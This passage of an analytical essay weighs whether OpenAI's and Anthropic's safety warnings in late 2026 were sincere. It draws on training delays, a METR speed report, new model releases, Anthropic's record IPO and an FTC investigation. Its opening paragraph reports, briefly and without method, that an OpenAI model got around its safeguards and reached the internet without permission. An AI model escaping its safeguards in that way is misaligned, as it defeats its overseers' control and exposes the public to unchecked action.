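Both companies did slow down somewhat. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after a model inside the company got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic had put off the main stage of training its next model until at least January, and that no security incident had forced it to. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also reports that after training a model that advances the field, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using it for research on improving later models.

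The waiting period is short. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of task AI can complete grows by only about 9 percent in two weeks, and Amodei himself calls the wait a small first step. The delay in training is a larger concession. It is the hardest of Anthropic's actions that autumn to explain as a deliberate strategy, since nobody had required it and competitors could use the time. OpenAI's delay is weaker evidence of sincerity, because a company whose model has just escaped onto the internet has good commercial reasons to fix the problem first.

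Other evidence suggests that the slowdown had not gone far. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, explain that the researchers used the company's internal data from mid-August to late October. About four of those 11 weeks came before Amodei's essay, and the comparison was with the previous year, so the report doesn't show that Anthropic sped up after the essay called for a slowdown. It does show how much room the company had to slow down. Anthropic had also invited METR in, which would have been unwise if it wanted only to appear cautious.

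Four days after that report, Anthropic released two new versions of its best model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI followed mid-month with GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The two companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September, and Amodei had never proposed to stop releasing products. But the companies were still competing for customers about as hard as before. This fits opportunism well, but it fits sincere belief only if the companies thought these models were safe enough.

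### Investors and the regulator

AI stocks fell during the September alarm, so the warnings did not immediately enrich shareholders. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. If that was the real reason, the company gave up, or at least postponed, a great deal of money. But a company can postpone a share sale for many reasons, and citing safety makes it look better than most of the others would.

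Anthropic went public on 19 November, and two months of warnings from its chief executive evidently did not deter investors. The company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price rose 17 percent on the first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

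Anthropic released its new models ten days before the share sale and announced the delay in training 11 days after it, which is the order an opportunist would have chosen. But Amodei had called for a slowdown in September, when investors could still refuse to buy, and a strategist worried about the share price would have kept quiet until December. The shares fell below $83 within a week of the sale, before the delay was public. Fortune reported that by 4 December they stood about 45 percent above $83. Many things move a share price, so the rise doesn't prove that investors liked the delay. It does suggest that the delay cost Anthropic less than its supporters might assume, and a sacrifice that costs little is weak evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's refusal to drop its conditions for the Pentagon, which cost it government business, is better evidence.

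If the companies hoped their warnings would earn them friendly regulators, they have not found one in the Federal Trade Commission. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation of possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

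The subpoenas are only modest evidence against the idea that the companies had a strategy, since a strategy can fail. They are better evidence against the claim that talk of catastrophe protects companies from existing law. The commission already had the power to investigate unfair and deceptive business practices, so it did not need a new statute on superintelligence. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, as well as the companies' privacy policies, in the same investigation.
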